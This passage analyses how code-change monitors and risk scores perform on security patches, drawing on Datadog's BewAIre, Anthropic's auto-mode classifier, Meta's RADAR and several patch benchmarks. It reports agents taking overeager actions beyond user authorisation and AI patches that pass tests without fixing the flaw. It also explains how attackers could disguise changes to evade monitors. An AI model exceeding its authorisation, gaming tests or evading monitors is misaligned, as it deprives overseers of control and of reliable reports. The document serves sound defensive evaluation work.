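Lamb and colleagues report an accuracy above 99.3% on "a representative dataset of hundreds of PRs", a balanced accuracy above 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.03%. They don't give the detection rate for that dataset. But if the figures all describe the same dataset, the balanced accuracy implies a detection rate d of about 87%:

(d + 0.9997) / 2 = 0.935, so d ≈ 0.87

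The monitor would then miss about 13% of harmful changes, or somewhat fewer, since the published accuracies are minimums. An overall error rate of 0.7% would imply that about 5% of the dataset was malicious, or about 31 attacks in a set of 600 pull requests. The monitor would have missed four of them.

A dataset of this size is too small to measure the false-positive rate, though, because one false alarm in a set of 600 would give a rate of about 0.17%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.03% would require the monitor to clear about 10,000 harmless changes without a false alarm.

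The figure may instead come from the months in shadow mode, which would have provided more than enough pull requests and better evidence about false alarms than a small test set. The estimate of 87% detection would barely change, because with an accuracy of 99.3%, the test set can have produced few false alarms anyway. But live use provides little evidence about detection, because staff investigate only the changes that the monitor flags.

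Doutre and colleagues report that with the two-stage redesign of 2026, accuracy on their 690 test diffs rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, which corresponds to a drop from 18 errors to one. The second stage apparently removed all 17 of the first stage's false positives without missing another attack. But 17 false alarms in 690 diffs is about 2.5%, some 80 times the earlier rate of 0.03%. The rate may be higher because the test set includes harmless changes chosen because they look risky, or because the engineers made the first stage more sensitive once a second stage could correct it. Datadog has not published a separate false-alarm rate for security fixes.

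In a comparison from outside the company, Wyss and colleagues tested three models, now old, on 2,000 ordinary npm updates and 209 malicious packages and updates. All three caught every malicious sample. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 8 of the ordinary updates (0.4%), GPT-4-Turbo 16 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 75. Gemini flagged 19 of 1,000 updates to popular packages but 56 of 1,000 updates to packages chosen at random. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of harmless change may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and prompt.

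The perfect detection rate is also partly due to the kind of attacks tested. Of the 209 malicious samples, 163 appear to come from a single campaign and run similar obfuscated cryptocurrency miners. It is much easier to distinguish a hidden miner from a routine update than to distinguish a reversed security fix from the fix itself.

### False alarms on large diffs

BewAIre labels a split diff malicious if any piece gets a malicious verdict, so each extra piece makes a false alarm more likely. If each harmless piece independently has a probability p of getting a malicious verdict, a harmless diff split into k pieces has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of being labeled malicious.

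| False-positive rate per piece | 1 piece | 7 pieces | 50 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.8% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The pieces of a diff often resemble one another, so the model probably tends to get several wrong together. If so, the true rates for long diffs would be lower than those in the table, but still higher than the rate for one piece.

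Datadog has good reasons to split large diffs, since the model's judgment got worse on them and attackers use them to hide malicious code. Most security fixes are short enough not to need splitting. But many programs receive security fixes by upgrading a library, and large dependency upgrades are among the diffs BewAIre has to split. The rule therefore produces extra false alarms on some of the changes users most need to install quickly.

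A second stage helps here because it investigates a false alarm on one piece before anyone receives an alert. Doutre and colleagues tried several ways of presenting large packages to this stage. They preferred giving the model an outline of the code and letting it open files as needed, which avoids combining separate verdicts. But they compared the methods only on malicious packages, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

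### A second stage removes good and bad flags

Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of a similar design. Its programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user before it runs commands or changes files, and users approve 93% of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides for them. The first stage is told to block when unsure, and it answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before it decides.

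Anthropic measured misses on simulated data theft and on real overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Measure | Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

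The second stage sees only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it can confirm or remove each flag. It prevents a false alarm when it removes a wrong flag but creates a miss when it removes a correct one, and it can't catch harmful actions that the first stage let through. Anthropic's rates imply that it removed about 95% of the wrong flags, 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of the correct flags on data theft. This can be a good trade when harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones.

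In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not authorised it to overwrite the branch's history. A classifier that looks for innocent explanations will clear many harmless actions but also some harmful ones. The risk is especially high with security code, because almost any change to a login check could be a fix.

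The size of the increase in misses is uncertain. With 52 cases, 17% means nine misses, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The error rates also depend on what the classifier reads. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue for its actions, but keeps the user's requests. A version given only the actions missed the fewest harmful ones, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. For a code monitor, the closest equivalent to a user's request might be a bug report from someone other than the patch's author.

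Anthropic also limits the disruption from a wrong block. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer approach, and it usually finds one after a single retry. The system stops for human input only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Otherwise, even a low false-positive rate would disrupt long tasks. At a rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier judges 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block.

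Retrying would help less with security patches. An agent that can't use one command can often use another, but it can't repair a login check without changing it. The agent could rewrite the patch until the monitor accepts it, but this would not necessarily improve the code. If the monitor doesn't accept the patch, it still has to wait for a person to review it.

Anthropic's rates don't measure how well the classifier screens patches. The classifier judges actions such as shell commands and web requests, but edits to files inside the project skip it because people can review them later through version control. An honest fix and a planted flaw would both go through. Anthropic says the system is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

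### What exclusions may hide

Excluding a pattern that causes false alarms may also hide attacks that match it. Datadog found a similar tradeoff when it used language models to assess the findings of its static-analysis tool, which searches code for flaws without running it. Prompts that filtered out more false positives risked missing real issues. Attackers can exploit this tradeoff in a malice monitor by making their changes look like something it ignores, and test code is an obvious candidate. In 2024 an attacker hid much of a backdoor in the compression library xz-utils inside files disguised as test data.

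The risk is greatest in security code, where attacks and repairs look most alike. Datadog warns the staff who handle its alerts that changes involving admin privileges or secrets can resemble an attack and cause false positives. Datadog doesn't say that it excludes such changes from screening, but the warning alone could encourage a busy reviewer to dismiss a real attack.

Suppose that a monitor raises 50 false flags a week on security-sensitive diffs, and a new exclusion removes 40 of them. If half of the attacks on this code also match the exclusion, a 90% detection rate would fall to 45%. The team would notice the drop in false flags but not the drop in detection, because nobody reviews the changes that the monitor clears.

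Lamb and colleagues answer this concern with continued testing. Datadog's penetration testers and attack-simulation teams try to deceive the monitor, and regular additions to the dataset can reveal when an exclusion has become too broad. Engineers can also close a specific gap without making the monitor more sensitive overall. For example, when BewAIre's first stage accepted web domains that imitated Datadog's own, Doutre and colleagues added an automatic check against a list of likely imitations.

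This is a good answer if the tests include attacks that resemble honest patches, but the published results include little evidence about such attacks. Datadog lists malicious code injection, theft of secrets, malicious packages and tampering with automated builds among the attacks the monitor covers. BewAIre detected every malicious commit in Datadog's collection of known npm compromises, as well as the February 2026 attack on Datadog's own repository. The examples Datadog describes in detail hid commands in encoded text or sent credentials to an outside server, which honest security fixes rarely do. Lamb and colleagues don't report how many of the simulated attacks succeeded, or whether any were disguised as security fixes. A team could test whether its monitor distinguishes such attacks from honest fixes by adding honest fixes and their reversals to its dataset, as Chen and colleagues did,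 and running the monitor on both after each new exclusion.

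## The case for ranking changes by risk and reviewing the riskiest

A team that can't make false alarms rare on security code can instead change what a flag means. Expert attention is limited, so on this view a company should release low-risk changes without review and use the time saved to review the rest. A flag on a change to a login check then means only that the change is important enough to review, not that anyone suspects its author. Flagging an honest patch isn't a mistake if the patch deserved a second look.

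Meta has built such a system because its programmers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year and that the average change roughly doubled in size. They attribute over 80% of the growth in volume to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

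### How Meta scores risk

Meta ranks code changes by its Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident such as an outage. Unlike a suspicion score, it concerns accidents rather than intent. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta developed the score to relax code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company held back most changes.

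The version then in use was a logistic regression, a formula that combines weighted facts about a diff, such as how many files it touches, how often its author has changed code before, whether the code belongs to a critical service and whether the same file has been involved in an earlier incident. Abreu and colleagues then trained language models on past diffs, labeled by whether each had caused an incident. These models read a diff's title, test plan and code.

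They tested the models on about 181,000 later diffs, of which 305 had caused incidents. The last column below follows from their figures for the best language model.

| Share of diffs held back | Incidents caught, regression | Incidents caught, best language model | Held diffs that would cause an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 0.3% |

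More than 99% of flagged diffs do not fail. The score is much more useful for choosing what to release. About one in 2,600 diffs in the lower-scoring half caused an incident, compared with one in 340 in the upper half. According to Meta (2025), using the score allowed more than 10,000 changes to go through with minimal effect on production during a major 2024 event that would previously have brought a freeze.

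Amazon's Prime Video has tried a similar model. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports a precision of 92.6% and a detection rate of 78.8% on production data from 2024. That precision is far above Meta's partly because incidents are more common at Prime Video, where about 5% of commits cause them. If about 5% of the commits in the test data also caused incidents, a model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 29% at Meta's incident rate.

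### What happens to a flagged diff

Meta ran a randomised trial of the other half of the approach, giving risky changes extra attention. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports the trial, which covered more than 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, the system assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another recommended expert. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

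The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. Because Meta assigned the diffs at random, this is good evidence that the flags changed what people did, but weaker evidence that the flags prevented defects. The model's score depends on the test plan as well as the code, so an author might lower it by writing a longer test plan.

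People also want to know why the system flagged their work. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the blocks of changed lines that the model had weighted most heavily. In 54% of test diffs, the top two blocks included a line that had caused the outage. Those two blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average. Judging by the published percentages, the test set appears to have had only 26 diffs, and the paper doesn't compare the method with choosing blocks at random.

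Engineers gave 55 pieces of feedback, of which 48 were negative. One complaint was that the model could highlight code that had made the diff look safer. On a security fix, it might highlight a new length check without showing whether the check made the patch look safer or riskier.

### How RADAR removes the reviewer

Meta's RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) uses a low score to release changes. A diff written by a person has to pass four kinds of check:

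1. RADAR first checks eligibility. It excludes drafts, rejected diffs and diffs whose automatic tests are not in an acceptable state. The author needs a suitable role or a record of recent changes, and must belong to an on-call rotation. RADAR also excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and anything that requires additional review.
2. It then checks the content for forbidden phrases and for files on a blocklist.
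3. A review agent, which is a language model, reads the code. It must place every change in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security flaw, disqualifies the diff.
4. The Diff Risk Score must also be low enough. By default, only the lowest-scoring 5% of diffs qualify.

A diff that passes can merge immediately with deferred review, meaning a person reads it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't spell out, to decide whether to waive that review too.

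Deferring review often makes sense for an incomplete security fix, because the patch fixes part of the vulnerability at once and the reviewer can ask for the rest later. But if the patch contains a planted flaw, the damage may happen before anyone reviews it.

AI-written diffs follow a similar route, with looser limits on the score. Many come from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for a particular kind of change. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents and few reverts in the past 60 days. Its diffs must also fall in the lowest-scoring 20%, or the lowest 50% if the runbook is on an approved list. If they pass, they merge without human review after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Meta-approved scripts that always make the same specified transformation can skip both the review agent and the score. Each organisation within Meta can adjust the limits,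 and one effectively ignores the score for automated diffs and relies on the review agent.

### What the results support

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study. During the rollout, Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the lower-scoring half of diffs could qualify instead of only the lowest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, and 26.31% passed the verification that precedes deferred review. Adams and colleagues say the change increased the yield, but they don't give either rate for the earlier period, so the size of the increase is unknown.

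Incidents were one-fiftieth as common among diffs that RADAR reviewed as among other diffs, and reverts were one-third as common. If other diffs caused incidents at about two in a thousand, the overall rate Liu and colleagues give for Meta, RADAR's diffs would have caused about 20 incidents, compared with about 1,070 at the other diffs' rate. But RADAR selects diffs that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whether or not a person reads them. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the risk score alone split diffs into two halves whose incident rates differed nearly eightfold. RADAR's other checks also select for safety, and its total includes about 200,000 diffs that it reviewed but did not merge.

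The relevant comparison is with the same diffs under human review. Adams and colleagues offer one piece of evidence in a footnote. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is encouraging, but it relies on Meta's own staff judging in hindsight.

The results also don't show that relaxing the threshold was safe. The incident and revert rates cover the whole set of diffs and aren't split into before and after the change. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta may have changed models, validation rules and the mix of eligible diffs at about the same time, and that some regressions never become recorded incidents.

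The time savings are also hard to interpret. The median time RADAR's diffs spent in and waiting for review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed diffs. Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publication to closing, but no duration can fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 70% or 77%. RADAR's diffs were probably also simpler, so some of the difference would remain even if humans had reviewed them.

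### Where RADAR would send a security fix

RADAR has no general category for security-sensitive diffs. Its review agent looks for signs that a diff introduces a security vulnerability, such as exposed secrets, database injection or authentication bypasses. A diff that merely touches authentication code doesn't automatically go to a person unless its team has required additional review or put the files on a blocklist. Meta can also permanently bar runbooks that target sensitive areas.

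The agent's list of safe changes includes "defensive programming additions". The one-line length check in the network program fits that description well and could pass if its risk score were low. The later, more complete repair deletes the old check and writes a new one, and the agent might treat the deletion as a security risk. The better patch could therefore be the one held for review.

A harmful change could also pass as something on the safe list. Removing a necessary check can look like removing dead code, and a change to a permission rule can look like refactoring.

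The Diff Risk Score adds some indirect protection. Code with a history of incidents and code in critical services score higher, and both probably include many login systems. But a rarely changed parser with no recorded incidents could score low and still be easy to attack. The exclusion of open-source code is stricter. If Google's automated repairs to open-source projects went through RADAR, a human would review every one. Adams and colleagues report no separate results for security code and leave tuning RADAR by code area to future work.

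### When every change is a security patch

Ranking by subject matter saves the most time when sensitive changes are rare. In the invented company with 10,000 diffs a week, 500 are security-sensitive, so experts who read only those can skip 95% of the diffs. If a separate pipeline produces 500 security patches a week and 475 of them touch sensitive code, the same rule lets the experts skip only 25, or 5%.

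Reviewers with time to check 50 patches a week would have to choose among 475 with the same priority. If one were harmful and they chose at random, they would have about an 11% chance of checking it. Ranking these patches by risk would raise that chance to a little over 42% if the ranking worked as well as Meta's best model did on ordinary incidents.

No one has shown that such a ranking exists. Several of the facts that make Meta's regression useful, such as a critical service or a history of incidents in the file, may apply to most security patches and so do little to distinguish them. Abreu and colleagues found that their best language model also worked in a second organisation at Meta, where the 10% of diffs it rated riskiest accounted for 39.4% of incidents. This is evidence that the score transfers between groups of programmers, but not that it can rank diffs that all make the same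 kind of change.

The effect of a percentile threshold depends on which changes are ranked. If a company calculates the 50th percentile across all its code, nearly every security patch may fall in the riskier half and go to a human reviewer. If it calculates the percentile within the patch pipeline, half of the patches skip human review, however dangerous they are. A patch team would need a limit based on the estimated chance of harm, and enough past patch failures to estimate that chance.

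Some of Meta's ways to reduce risk also work less well for security patches. An author can clear a high-risk flag by adding a plan for safe rollback, such as a switch that turns the new code off. Switching off a security patch reopens the vulnerability, and releasing it gradually leaves some users exposed. The Diff Risk Score doesn't measure the risk of leaving the vulnerability unpatched, which has to be weighed against the risk of a bad patch.

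### What reviewers want before they start

A patch might also get a quicker review if it comes with better evidence. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Most of the practitioners had reviewed more than 20 such pull requests.

If a change to security-sensitive code passed the automatic tests, only 8.4% of survey respondents were likely to accept it without further explanation when a human wrote it, and 5.4% when an AI did. For low-risk cleanup, the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. Reviewers already seem to rank changes by subject matter, and on security code the author makes little difference to them. The gap between human and AI authors may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the survey always asked about human-written changes first and its question about AI put more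 emphasis on the need for explanation.

The survey also asked what people require before they review an AI-written pull request in detail, and what makes them postpone or skip the review. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Required before review | Share | Reason to postpone or skip | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 66.5% | Vague or generic description | 64.9% |
| Clear description or intent | 56.9% | Very large change, not divided up | 51.0% |
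| Known person who will maintain the code | 41.8% | No tests for changed behaviour | 51.0% |
| Explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% | Unfamiliar code without context | 46.4% |

These are self-reports rather than observations of what people do. Rahman and colleagues also recruited mainly from open-source projects, so companies with private code may have different habits.

A clear rationale would help a reviewer find the relevant code and judge whether the fix is complete, and a vague description was the most common reason to postpone a review. But a clear rationale would conflict with the practice of describing security fixes vaguely until users have updated. A team could resolve this by keeping the full explanation in a private bug report that reviewers can open. Even then, an explanation is weak evidence of honesty, because attackers can write one too.

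Provenance, the record of where a change came from, is harder to fake if the author doesn't control it. Some respondents who described how their practices had changed asked which parts of a pull request were generated and which a person had edited. For a security patch, a more useful record would link the diff to the crash that prompted it and the system that produced it. This would support the claim that there was a flaw to repair, but it wouldn't rule out a second change hidden in the same diff.

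A named owner can answer reviewers' questions and repair the patch if it fails. Some respondents wanted a domain owner to review any AI-written change to authentication, permissions or secrets, which would bring in the right expertise but take up the time of the scarcest reviewers. Knowing who owns a patch is less useful for judging intent, since the attacker behind the xz-utils backdoor had become one of the project's maintainers.

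These requirements therefore do more to speed up the review of an honest fix than to show that the fix is honest. They could still clear some false alarms. For example, if a monitor flags a deleted length check, a reviewer who has the original crash report and can ask a knowledgeable owner can find out much sooner why the check had to be removed.

### Predicting outages and predicting attacks

The most serious objection to using Meta's score against attackers is that Meta trained it on past incidents. Most outages are accidents, and people notice them. A successful backdoor may cause no outage, and it would then count as harmless in the training data. An attacker can also lower the score by making a small change to a rarely edited file and submitting it from an experienced developer's stolen account.

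Reviewing only the higher-scoring half of changes could catch fewer attacks than reviewing them all. Suppose reviewers have ten minutes for every change and would recognise 30% of attacks in that time. If they skip the lower-scoring half, they can spend twenty minutes on each remaining change, and suppose they then recognise 45% of the attacks they review. They catch more attacks overall only if the higher-scoring half contains more than two-thirds of them, since 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30. Meta's best model put 88.5% of incidents in the higher-scoring half. If the score had no relation to attacks, that half would contain 50% of them, and overall detection would fall to 22.5%. It would fall further if attackers learned how to score low.

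One good argument for ranking is that people may not be able to review every change. Adams and colleagues describe large groups at Meta with thousands of diffs waiting for review. If people can read only half of the changes, choosing them by a score unrelated to attacks does no worse than choosing at random, provided that attackers can't exploit the score. The labels are also somewhat related to attacks, because Meta's definition of an incident includes serious security and privacy problems.

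A stronger reply is that the risk score can be combined with other checks. RADAR's review agent separately looks for security flaws, and a company could add a monitor of intent such as Datadog's, releasing a change without review only if both the estimated risk and the suspicion were low. This would bring back the monitor's false alarms on honest patches, though each would lead to an ordinary review instead of a security investigation. The company would also depend on the monitor to catch attacks that cause no outage. Adams and colleagues report no test of RADAR on deliberately harmful diffs. Auditing a random sample of released changes would be a poor substitute for such a test, because a 1% sample would miss any given attack 99% of the time.

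## The case for testing a patch before a person reads it

Monitors and risk scores rely mainly on a patch's text, its author and the history of the code. But a computer can also test whether a security patch stops a particular attack that worked before the change. On this view, a team should run that test before anyone asks whether the patch looks suspicious. A patch that fails goes back to its author without taking an expert's time, and one that passes reaches the reviewer with evidence of what it does.

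1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises teams to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and to keep experts on the code as final reviewers.

### What each test rules out

To test the one-line length check in the invented network program, the team needs a working exploit, in this case a packet that states a length of 5,000. They build the old program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports an error when a program reads or writes outside its allocated memory, and send it the packet. The sanitizer reports an overflow, so the flaw is real. A test like this would probably have shown that the OpenSSL flaw that more than 80 AI agents endorsed did not exist, because nobody could have used it to decrypt a message.

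The team then applies the patch and sends the same packet again, and the new line rejects it. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the exploit in two isolated environments that differ only in the patch, so any change in the result must come from the patch. A line that rejected only packets with a stated length of exactly 5,000 would also reject this packet, but an attacker could get past it by stating 5,001. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists such narrow checks, along with disabling the whole feature, among the ways a patch can pass a test without repairing anything.

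Regression tests, which check that existing functions still work, would catch a patch that rejected every packet. Fuzzing generates many variants of the exploit and of ordinary packets. It might produce the ten-byte packet with a stated length of 200, which the one-line check lets through. If the test gives the program exactly ten bytes of memory for that packet, the sanitizer reports the read past the end of that memory. But many network programs receive every packet into one large buffer. Such a program would read leftover data from an earlier packet, the sanitizer would report nothing, and the incomplete patch would pass.

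| Step | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the exploit on the old code | An imaginary flaw | The patch |
| Apply the patch and build the program | A patch that doesn't compile | Anything the patch does when it runs |
| Run the exploit again | A patch that leaves the known attack working | Other routes to the same flaw |
| Run the regression tests | Damage to behaviour that the tests cover | Damage elsewhere |
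| Fuzz for variants | Errors that the fuzzer triggers and the sanitizer detects | Wrong results that cause no error, and inputs the fuzzer never tries |

Compiling is, on its own, weak evidence that a patch works. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had a small model revise its patches to get them to compile. More patches compiled, but they became less like the human fixes, and some compiled only because the model had deleted code or left a placeholder. Similarity to the human fix is no better a test, because an unchanged copy of the vulnerable function outscored every model's patches on a common similarity measure.

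Tests can also reject valid patches. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had software maintainers review AI patches for ordinary bugs and found that the automatic tests had rejected valid patches for one issue out of 27. People had already screened those tests for this fault, so a typical project's tests may reject valid patches more often.

### How often AI patches are wrong

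Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct only if it also fixes the defect. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies this distinction to security, where a plausible patch can leave the original vulnerability in place or add a new one.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 12 language models on 23 known flaws in Python projects, and counted a repair only if the original exploit no longer worked. The best model repaired five, and the average success rate was about 7%. Most failed attempts changed the wrong part of the code. The models had access to only the vulnerable files, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, which can explore a whole project and run their own tests.

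In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) examined 319 model-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. The paper names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another. Only 24.8% of the patches were fully correct, and 51.4% failed both the exploit test and the functional tests. The mean score was 0.251 for security and 0.832 for function. Al-Maamari concludes that models preserve a program's behaviour much better than they repair its flaws.

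That contrast comes largely from the scoring. The security score is all or nothing, so its mean is the share of patches that stopped the exploit. The functionality score is the share of tests a patch passes, so a patch that breaks one test in a thousand scores 0.999. If functionality were also scored all or nothing, its mean would be about 0.35, because only 112 of the 319 patches passed every functional test. It is more worrying that 33 of those 112 left the flaw exploitable, because a project that ran only its ordinary tests would have accepted them.

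Agents that can run code do much better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of agent and model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on 63 crashes from a DARPA contest. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash and saw the error output after each failure. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63, compared with 33 for an agent from 2025.

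Team Atlanta also reviewed all 630 results by hand. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong, depending on the agent. The most common fault among the 145 wrong patches was changing the program's normal behaviour (55 cases), followed by suppressing the crash without removing its cause (38). In one task, based on the network tool Wireshark, many agents sized a memory operation using a length taken from the packet itself. To rule out the same mistake in the invented patch, a reviewer would have to find out where `packet_len` comes from.

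The FLAWED study from 1Password, a password-manager company, found a much higher failure rate. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws, each of which needed changes in several places. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose flaws less than about two months old so that the models would not have memorized the published fixes. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. Of 6,080 patches, 26.0% were clean fixes and another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. When prompts contained only correct guidance, 31% of patches were clean fixes.

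These figures are uncertain because language models graded the patches. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, the graders were the two models under test, and they agreed with the researchers' reviews only 65.9% of the time. For one flaw, in the Linux kernel, the official fix that the graders treated as correct contained a bug. By the critique's count, 248 patches repeated this bug, and the graders caught 24 of them. Even if the graders had passed the other 224 as clean, correcting this error would lower the share of clean fixes only from 26% to about 22%. Other grading errors could move the share in either direction. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that FLAWED contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default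 tool settings may have held the agents back. FLAWED is reasonable evidence that models often fail on hard flaws, but not a reliable estimate of how often.

It also has no human comparison, and people write incomplete fixes too. The kernel maintainers wrote the faulty fix that misled the graders. Wang and colleagues cite an incomplete repair to PyYAML, a Python library, that still let attackers run their own code.

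### Why stopping the known exploit isn't enough

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of recent models. It tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. On an earlier set of tasks, about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them. Shen and colleagues therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so that an agent couldn't find the right place to patch just by reading the report.

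For each flaw, they fuzzed the program for twenty minutes to collect more inputs that caused the same crash and ordinary inputs that did not. They then ran each patched program on both sets, ran the project's tests, and compared its output with that of a version they had repaired themselves. The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent and model | Stopped the known exploit | Also stopped its variants | Also behaved correctly |
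|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

A team that tested only the known exploit would rate GPT-5 far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini's agent solved slightly more tasks. Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task raised the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

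Many of the wrong patches treat the symptom. One example is a patch for a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one case it failed to, and the part of mruby that runs the program crashed when it tried to read an ordinary value as an array. The agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the known exploit. But the compiler still packed the arguments wrongly, and other routines could still crash. If the first argument was an array, it passed the check and mruby silently used the wrong data.

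The results also show how much work testing could save a reviewer. The table below uses the GPT-5.6 Sol patches from Codex. A patch counts as wrong if it failed any check, or if it passed them all but Shen and colleagues found by hand that it left part of the cause in place, as about nine did.

| Tests before a person reads the patch | Patches to read | Wrong patches among them |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploit only | 207 | 90 (43%) |
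| All checks except the output comparison | 144 | 27 (19%) |
| All checks | 126 | 9 (7%) |

With the full set of checks, the reviewer reads 81 fewer patches, and far fewer of the ones they read are wrong. But the last row isn't achievable in practice, because it requires a correct version of the program, and a team that had one wouldn't need the patch. A team could compare the patched program with the old one instead, but a correct patch sometimes changes the output deliberately. The middle row is a more realistic target, though slightly optimistic, since Shen and colleagues also used their repaired version to sort the fuzzer's inputs. Its error rate of about one in five is close to what Team Atlanta found for the best agents on a different set of flaws.

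### When a false alarm finds a bad patch

When a monitor flags an honest patch that doesn't work, the flag is wrong about the author's intent, but it can still prevent a bad merge. With failure rates like these, that could happen often.

Suppose AI agents write 500 honest patches a week, 200 of them wrong, and a monitor flags 10% of patches whether or not they work. All 50 flags are false alarms because the patches are honest, but 20 of them happen to lead a reviewer to a wrong patch. If the team tests first and catches 180 of the wrong patches, the monitor checks the remaining 320 and flags 32, only two of which are wrong. Each remaining flag is then less likely to lead a reviewer to a wrong patch, but testing first is still worthwhile because it cuts false alarms by about a third and catches far more wrong patches than the monitor did by accident.

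A partial fix that blocks the known exploit but breaks part of a feature may be worth merging for a few days if attackers are already using the exploit, as long as the bug report stays open and somebody keeps working on the cause. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* argues that such a patch is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. That is true if the team then closes the report.

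### Asking for proof before maintainers see a report

Some open-source projects apply the first of these tests to bug reports, which AI tools now send in large numbers. Popular projects used to receive two or three a week, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that some now get hundreds at once. A project can require each report to include a reproducer, which is an input or program that triggers the flaw. The blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* (2026) roughly estimates that this reduces the proportion of junk about tenfold. The requirement helps because a model that can write a convincing report of an imaginary flaw in seconds still can't produce a working reproducer for it.

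Microsoft built a similar filter into MDASH. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026), some agents flag suspicious code and others try to refute those findings. The system then groups duplicates, and finally another set of agents tries to prove that each flaw exists. MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner* reports that MDASH demonstrates an exploit where possible, so some findings may reach people without one.

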